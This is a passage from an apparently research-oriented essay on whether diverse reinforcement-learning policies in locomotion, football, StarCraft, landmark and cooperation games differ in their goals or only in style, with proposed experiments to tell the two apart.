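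The task reward can also have several parts, as in the forward task of Flageat and colleagues. Here is a simpler example:

reward = speed − 0.1 × energy

Suppose the reward is speed minus 0.1 times energy used. A policy that runs at speed 3 and uses 10 units of energy scores 3 − 1 = 2, and one that runs at speed 4 and uses 20 units scores 4 − 2 = 2. Both policies may weigh speed and energy as the reward does, in which case they are indifferent between the two gaits and each settled on one by chance. But their weights may also differ. A policy that puts weight w on energy values the slow gait at 3 − 10w and the fast one at 4 − 20w, so it prefers the fast gait if w is below 0.1 and the slow gait if w is above 0.1. The fast runner might therefore have a weight of 0.05 and the slow runner a weight of 0.2. Because both gaits score the same under the training reward, those scores can't reveal whether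 the policies' weights differ.

Whether different weights count as different goals depends on how finely we describe a goal, as with the tennis player's margin of victory. Either way, we could measure the difference in weights in an environment where the two gaits no longer scored the same.

### What a gait reveals about a reward

Two recent studies of four-legged robots suggest that the same gait can be best for more than one reward, so we can rarely work out the reward from the gait.

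Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge the Gap*, trained a robot to follow speed commands using a reward with 13 terms. They kept 12 of the terms and changed the last, which penalised departures from a particular pattern of footfalls. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a pace, the legs on one side do, while a bound pairs the two front legs and the two back legs. In a pronk, all four feet leave the ground at once. The table shows how much of the time each policy's feet were in the positions typical of a trot, a pace or a bound:

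| Footfall term in the reward | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 74.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Pace | 0% | 73.3% | 0% |
| Bound | 0% | 0% | 35.9% |
| Pronk | 44.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Default (keep at least one front and one back foot down) | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 40.1% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows show that changing one term of a reward can change the gait. In the last three, different rewards led to much the same gait. The policy with the pronk reward trotted and never had all four feet in the air, so an observer would have no reason to suspect that its reward favoured pronking. Stasica and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of gait and training condition, so another random seed might have produced a pronk.

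In the same study, the bounding policies used an estimated 131 watts on average, the trotting ones 100 and the default ones 72. All the rewards had the same penalty on motor force, and the bounding robot used more power because bounding takes more. An observer could wrongly infer from the power use that the robot cared less about effort.

In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one controller on a single reward and imposed 11 gaits on it through coupled rhythms, one for each leg. The differences in gait therefore did not come from differences in reward. For each combination of speed and terrain, they measured which gait was best by energy use, steadiness of the body and smoothness of joint movement. Every gait was best by at least one measure in at least one combination. The trot kept the body steadiest in more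 than half of the combinations and used the least energy in about a quarter, so a robot could trot in pursuit of either goal.

They also used the same reward to train a controller that could coordinate its legs freely. This controller had the smoothest joint movement in most conditions, and they suggest that it may have optimised smoothness more than the other measures. However, the reward had no term for smooth joint movement, only a loosely related penalty on changes in the controller's commands, so someone who inferred the reward from what the gait did best would have been wrong.

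Biologists have had similar difficulty with animals. Bellegarda and Ijspeert cite evidence that horses start galloping before it becomes the more economical gait, apparently in response to the force on their muscles and bones. This conflicts with the common explanation that animals change gait to save energy.

We can learn more about a policy's goal from how it chooses among several gaits than from any one gait. Bellegarda and Ijspeert then trained three networks to choose among the 11 gaits, each with its own criterion. On fairly flat ground, the network that minimised power often chose a walk, the one that kept the body steady chose a trot, and the one that kept joint movement smooth chose an amble, which neither of the other two used. These differences shrank at higher speeds, because all three networks relied more on bounding gaits. The best place to look for different criteria is therefore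 where the gaits have different advantages and the policy can perform all of them.

### Nothing else to want

Most of these environments give the policies nothing to choose between, which is a more basic limitation. The dog has nothing to do except stand, and the forward task has no coin, gem or second destination. These experiments therefore could not show whether two of the policies would go to different objects if offered a choice.

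Policies trained to move forward can have different goals. The forward task rewards distance along a fixed axis of the simulated world. If the robot always starts facing along that axis, a policy might seek to move along it or to go wherever its body points. The two goals coincide in training, as the coin and the corner do on the 5×5 grid. Sorting policies by foot contact would not separate the goals, because a policy with either one can use any of the gaits.

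The shared direction is therefore weaker evidence of a shared goal than it seems. It rules out goals that would have greatly reduced reward in training, such as running backwards, but the policies could still differ in other goals. A difference in style is the simplest explanation for their different gaits, but the environments left almost no room for other differences to appear.

### Tests for a difference in goals

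Researchers could separate the two meanings of "forward" by starting the robot facing 90 degrees to one side. A policy that seeks distance along the original axis should turn back towards it, while one that goes where its body points should run off to the side. The policy must be able to observe its heading to follow the axis, and the robot must be able to turn. Three of the six robots in the benchmark by Flageat and colleagues (the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah) move only in a vertical plane, so the test would need one of the others, such as the four-legged ant.

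A load on the dog's back would test whether it seeks a raised leg or only stands that way. If the load makes standing on three legs unstable and the dog puts its fourth foot down, the raised leg was only a way of standing that it could give up. If it keeps the leg up and falls, it may be seeking the raised leg, or it may never have learned to use that leg for support. To check whether it can use the leg, researchers could start the dog on all four feet, with a load light enough that either stance is safe, and see whether it can stay on four feet. They should increase the load gradually. Some controllers would tolerate a large increase, since the one trained by Bellegarda and Ijspeert also worked without retraining on a robot with five times the mass, though each robot used its own conversion from foot positions to joint angles.

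Researchers could offer the two runners two paths to the same place. Suppose the fast path allows a speed of 4 and uses 24 units of energy, while the slow path allows a speed of 3 and uses 10. With the training weight of 0.1 on energy, the fast path is worth 1.6 and the slow path 2, so a policy with that weight should take the slow path. A policy that still takes the fast path must put a weight of less than about 0.07 on energy, provided that it can use both paths and has learned how much energy each uses. Reducing the fast path's energy use to 16 would test the other runner. The fast path is then worth 2.4 at the training weight, so a policy that still prefers the slow path must have a weight above about 0.17.

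A policy trained on a single flat surface has never learned that some ground takes more effort, so its choice of path would be weak evidence about its goal. Researchers would need to train all the policies on varied ground with the same reward before offering them a choice of paths. Alternatively, they could take policies that can already perform several gaits, then change which gait takes the least effort.

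None of the studies that discovered these sets of policies reports such a test. Cully and colleagues scored their robots by walking speed or distance to a target, and Flageat and colleagues measured performance, diversity and repeatability. Kumar and colleagues used task reward, as did both papers on Zahavy's methods. Turning the robot would be the easiest first test, because it needs only a new starting position and could use existing trained policies.

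## What diverse policies in navigation and games differ in

Most locomotion tasks offer a policy only one outcome, but navigation tasks and games can offer several. An agent may be free to reach any of four landmarks, or to hunt alone or with a partner. Diverse policies in these settings could therefore differ in what they seek as well as in how they get it. Fu and colleagues, whose grid of five routes appeared earlier, call their method State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO). They also ran it on simulated football, battles in the video game StarCraft II and a landmark task.

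### An idle footballer raises the score

SIPO trains policies one after another, each maximising return while staying at least a set distance from every earlier one. The choice of distance measure matters because Fu and colleagues found that policies which look the same to people can score as highly diverse. In their example from a football simulator, one player stands idle at the back of the pitch while the others attack. If the idle player's network outputs random actions that have no effect, a measure that compares actions will show a large difference between two policies, even though the team plays the same way.

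SIPO compares the situations that policies reach instead of their actions:

D = E[g(d(s, s′))]

Here s and s′ are states visited by the two policies, d is the distance between those states, and g is a function that rescales the distance. In football, the state lists the positions and velocities of the ball and the attacking players. When Fu and colleagues added the players' actions, the average number of distinct strategies among four policies fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in one 11-player scenario and from 2.7 to 1.0 in another. It stayed at 3.0 in a scenario with only three attackers. With more players on the pitch, more actions make no difference to the attack.

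Comparing states only partly removes the problem. A spare player wandering at the back would change the state without changing the attack. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce policies that differ only in irrelevant features.

They also had to change how they counted football strategies. They first used state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread, but four policies from ordinary training that kept passing to the same player scored higher (0.0397) than four SIPO policies with four different passing patterns (0.0378). They then counted passing routes instead. For each policy, they took an episode in which the team scored, listed which player was nearest the ball at each moment, and removed repeats and moments when the ball was between players. Two policies with the same list counted as one strategy.

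### Different attacks on the same goal

In the smallest scenario, three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper. Fu and colleagues report six distinct strategies that people can interpret, and describe several from a run of seven policies. In the first policy, all three players join the attack, which distracts the defender. The second and sixth pass quickly to get round the defender and then shoot. The third and seventh play a "one-two", in which a player passes to a teammate and gets the ball back beyond the defender.

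SIPO also found four strategies at best, and about three on average over several runs, in each of two 11-player scenarios, a counter-attack and a corner kick. The strategies differ in which players receive the ball and who shoots. Ordinary training with four random seeds found 2.7 strategies on average in the three-attacker scenario, so chance alone produced nearly as much variety as SIPO in the simplest scenario. It found 1.7 in the counter-attack and 2.0 in the corner.

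These differences seem stylistic. All the policies were trained to score, and a passing route is one way to do so, just as the left edge of the 5×5 grid is one way to reach the coin. The seven policies in the three-attacker scenario scored in 64 to 93 percent of episodes on average. A team that was not trying to score would be unlikely to beat a defender and a goalkeeper that often.

However, the counting method guarantees some of this agreement. It uses only episodes in which the team scored, so every strategy it finds ends with the team scoring. If a policy pursued a different goal and scored only occasionally, the method would count only the episodes in which it scored.

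This matters most for the weaker policies. In the counter-attack, the four policies scored in 48, 44, 55 and 17 percent of episodes. SIPO accepts such differences for the sake of diversity, whereas the locomotion method of Zahavy and colleagues required 90 percent of the best reward. In the 83 percent of episodes where the fourth policy didn't score, it may have tried and failed, or competently done something else. Training also rewarded bringing the ball closer to the opponents' goal, so advancing the ball could have become an aim in itself, as collecting keys did in Keys and Chests.

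Fu and colleagues evaluated their football policies in the training scenarios, without changing the payoffs or rules. A simple test would be to remove the defender and leave the player on the ball with a clear shot, after checking that the player can score from there without passing. If a policy that usually plays a one-two now shoots at once, the one-two was only a means of scoring. If it passes first even when this makes a goal less likely, it may be seeking the exchange of passes, or it may be repeating a habit.

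### What other methods count as new

*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RSPO, a method that counts a run as new if the earlier policies would have been unlikely to take its actions. For each earlier policy π, RSPO adds up −log π(a|s) over the run and compares the total with a threshold. If every total exceeds its threshold, the run earns the ordinary task reward. Otherwise it earns only a bonus for actions that the earlier policies would rarely choose.

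*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to play several strategies, with an extra input that selects which one to use. Strategies count as different if a second network can identify which one is being played from the states visited. DGPO compares each strategy with the one most similar to it, so one unusual strategy cannot make up for two nearly identical ones.

Chen, Huang and colleagues found one strategy for the video game Pong that keeps the paddle at the bottom of the screen until the ball comes near, and another that keeps it at the top. The resting position is enough to tell them apart, but both move the paddle to meet the ball. In a StarCraft battle, one strategy attacks directly, while two others alternate between shooting and retreating, one drifting upwards and the other downwards. The three differ in tactics, but as far as anyone can tell from the battles,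 they all aim to defeat the enemy.

Zhou and colleagues found the footballer problem in StarCraft too. They scored sets of policies on a difficult map, using an existing diversity measure with a maximum of 1.000. A set from ordinary training scored 0.981, even though people saw it as a single strategy, and a set of four visibly different strategies scored 1.000. Attacking and then moving looks the same to a person as moving and then attacking, but the action probabilities at each moment are very different.

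Like Masood and Doshi-Velez's measure of trajectories, these definitions do not refer to what a policy seeks.

### Four landmarks that earn the same reward

Football attacks all end with the same kind of event, but policies in the landmark task end up in different places. In this task, an agent moves around a flat area containing four or five landmarks, and touching any of them earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. When Fu and colleagues trained four policies in sequence, the policies between them reached 3.5 of the four landmarks on average, compared with 2.0 when they were trained together.

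This raises the same question as the four destinations in Masood and Doshi-Velez's task. Each policy might have its own goal, or they might all share the goal of reaching any landmark but go to different ones.

The order of training gives some indication of which policies learned to seek a particular landmark. In this task, SIPO measures how different policies are by the distance between where their runs end. Training therefore penalised the fourth policy for stopping near any of the first three landmarks, which left only one that satisfied both parts of its training. The first policy had no such restriction. If any policy learned to seek one particular landmark, it is most likely the fourth. But the first may have done so too, because if it rarely visited the other landmarks, it had little opportunity to learn that they give the same reward.

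Moving a landmark would show whether a policy follows that landmark or returns to the old location. Zhou and colleagues used a similar task that already included part of this test. Its four landmarks had fixed positions in the easy version but appeared at random positions in the other two. RSPO found four distinct strategies in every version. A policy that reliably reaches the same landmark wherever it appears is not just heading for a fixed location. The policy receives only the landmarks' relative positions, so it can identify that landmark only by the order in which the coordinates are listed.

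Removing a policy's usual landmark would help show whether that landmark was only a means to a goal. If it was, the policy should go straight to another landmark. But this test is hard to run on a trained network. In the four-landmark version by Fu and colleagues, the policy always receives ten numbers, two for its own position and two for each landmark. Researchers would have to replace the missing landmark's coordinates with other values, which might never have appeared in training.

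Researchers could avoid this difficulty by leaving all the landmarks in place and adding another directly between the agent and its usual target. Touching the nearer landmark earns the same reward sooner. A policy whose goal is to reach any landmark should touch the nearer one, so if it steers round that landmark and continues to its usual target, its goal is that target in particular. The detour delays the reward, and at the discount factor of 0.997 used in training, a delay of 100 steps reduces the reward's value by about 26 percent.

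In the hardest version of the task by Zhou and colleagues, the landmarks give rewards of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, but those with higher rewards are smaller, and the most rewarding is only an eighth of the size of the least rewarding. A policy that heads for the largest landmark gives up 0.3 if it could reliably hit the smallest. But if it would hit the smallest less than about 77 percent of the time, the largest is the better choice for maximising reward. Researchers would need to know how accurately the policy can steer before treating its choice as a preference.

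### Cooperation and caution in trust dilemmas

In games with several players, policies may also behave differently because the best action can depend on what the other players will do. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) begins with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. In its example, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If the hunters choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets −10.

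Suppose a hunter expects the other to choose the stag with probability p. The expected payoffs are

stag: 4p − 10(1 − p)

hare: 3p + 1(1 − p)

The stag is better only if p is above 11/12, or about 92 percent. A hunter who is 95 percent sure that the other will choose the stag should choose it too, and one who is 90 percent sure should choose the hare. The second hunter looks more risk-averse, but both maximise the same expected payoff and differ only in their beliefs about the other hunter.

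Chance in training can also decide which choice a policy makes. Tang and colleagues prove that, with these payoffs, ordinary training from a random starting point has at most about a 16 percent chance of leading both hunters to choose the stag. So two pairs of hunters with identical rewards can learn opposite behaviour because their networks started with different weights.

Another of their games, Escalation, has many such outcomes. Two agents earn 1 each time they step on a lit square together, but an agent left on it alone after L joint steps loses 0.9L. For every L, leaving together after L steps is an equilibrium, meaning neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 7.7 distinct strategies among ten policies. A pair that stops after three steps may want reward just as much as a pair that stops after ten, because each agent would lose by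 staying when its partner leaves. The two pairs earn different total rewards, though, whereas two gaits can be equally good solutions.

Researchers can separate goals from expectations by changing an agent's partner. Tang and colleagues did this in Monster-Hunt, a game on a 5×5 grid where a monster moves towards the nearest agent. An agent receives a reward of 2 for an apple, 5 for catching the monster with its partner, and −2 for meeting the monster alone. They trained one agent on these rewards with various partners, without telling it which partner it had, and then tested it with partners it had not met.

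The same policy, trained on one reward, behaved very differently with different partners. With a partner that tried to hunt together, the agent made 20.9 joint catches per episode and ate 3.3 apples. With a partner that only ate apples, it made 2.7 joint catches and ate 13.6 apples. Someone who didn't know that one policy had played both sets of games might have concluded that they were watching a cooperative agent and a selfish one with different goals.

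This result shows that cooperative and non-cooperative play can be two strategies for the same goal, but not that they always are. It also leaves open how to interpret a policy that fails to adapt. An agent trained with only one partner may keep eating apples beside a willing hunter because it never learned to hunt, which would be a capability failure.

### Policies trained under altered payoffs

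Tang and colleagues got their partner policies from *reward randomization*, which is a more plausible source of different goals than SIPO because it varies the task reward itself. SIPO trains all its policies on the same task reward and varies only the added diversity term. Reward randomization keeps the game's rules but draws new payoffs at random, trains a pair of agents on each set of payoffs, and then runs the trained agents in the original game.

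These are some of the results in Monster-Hunt:

| Joint catch | Apple | Meeting the monster alone | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Eat only apples and avoid the monster |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | Usually wait together in a corner for the monster, sometimes chase it together |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Reliably cooperate |

The agents in the first row had no reason to value a joint catch. In the original game, they behave much like agents trained on the original payoffs, because ordinary training there also ends with both agents eating apples. The two groups may therefore be like A and C on the training grid, which behave the same way there but have different goals. Pairing each agent with a reliable hunter could reveal the difference, but only if the agents trained on the original payoffs had somehow learned to make joint catches.

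In the second row, by contrast, runs with the same payoffs led to different ways of catching the monster, one patient and one active, so this difference looks stylistic.

The agents in the last row cooperate well in the original game, yet their training rewarded them just as much for meeting the monster alone. They may seek the monster and meet it together only because both are chasing it. A game with a partner that eats apples and never hunts would distinguish this goal from seeking joint catches. An agent that seeks joint catches should turn to something else, while one that seeks the monster should keep meeting it alone and lose 2 each time. Tang and colleagues recognise this distinction by including among their partners both an agent that always moves towards the monster and one that tries to hunt with others.

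Tang and colleagues ran the trained agents in the original game to find the pair with the highest original reward, then trained that pair further on the original payoffs. The first run doesn't test whether the agents' earlier aims have lasted, because the trained agents can't observe the payoffs and would play the same way whatever the payoffs were.

Further training changed the agents' behaviour in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In one version, an agent also loses reward when another eats part of it. The best pair of agents had trained to maximise a shared reward. After further training on individual payoffs, their average reward rose from 3.8 to 4.3, and hunts by a single agent rose from 0.4 to 0.7 per episode. Cooperative hunts fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, which is within the variation between seeds.

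The agents might have kept cooperating because they still valued each other's reward, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept earlier goals through later training. But hunting together also earns an agent reward in the original game, so agents that cared only about their own reward could cooperate too. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare these agents in situations where helping the partner lowers an agent's own reward and brings it no later benefit.

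### What the names of strategies describe

People usually identify these strategies by watching recordings and naming what they see. Zhou and colleagues consider this the best available way to tell strategies apart in StarCraft. The name "fire attractor and distant sniper", for example, describes one unit drawing the enemy's fire while the other shoots from a distance. But we can't tell from the name whether the first unit's policy aims to protect the second unit, to hold that position or only to win.

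Some names do not come from a policy's behaviour. "Counter-attack" is the simulator's name for a starting position in football, so it applies to both the policy that scored in 55 percent of episodes and the one that scored in 17 percent. A single name can also cover policies that a finer measure separates. For example, two teams can both play a one-two but use different players.

Other names suggest a motive that the training reward did not contain. The apple-eating agents in Monster-Hunt are said to "avoid" the monster, but they were neither punished nor rewarded for meeting it. They may have learned to go to apples, and usually left the monster behind as a result.

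When a larger agent eats its partner in Agar.io, Tang and colleagues usually call it an attack. But in a version with no penalty for losing mass, they found a smaller agent that waited in a corner for its partner to eat it, and they call this a sacrifice. That agent had trained on a shared reward, so it received half of what its partner gained. It may have been seeking the pair's total reward, or it may just have learned that waiting in the corner led to high reward.

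A related strategy has the agents take turns feeding each other. In the version without a penalty for lost mass, this can benefit both even if each counts only its own reward, because an agent gains when it eats and loses nothing when its partner does. The agents would look generous in recordings whether each sought its own reward or the pair's total. To test which an agent seeks, researchers could pair it with a partner that accepts food and never returns it. Provided it has trained with varied partners and can hunt alone, an agent that seeks only its own reward should stop giving, while one that seeks the pair's total should continue as long as feeding its partner raises that total.
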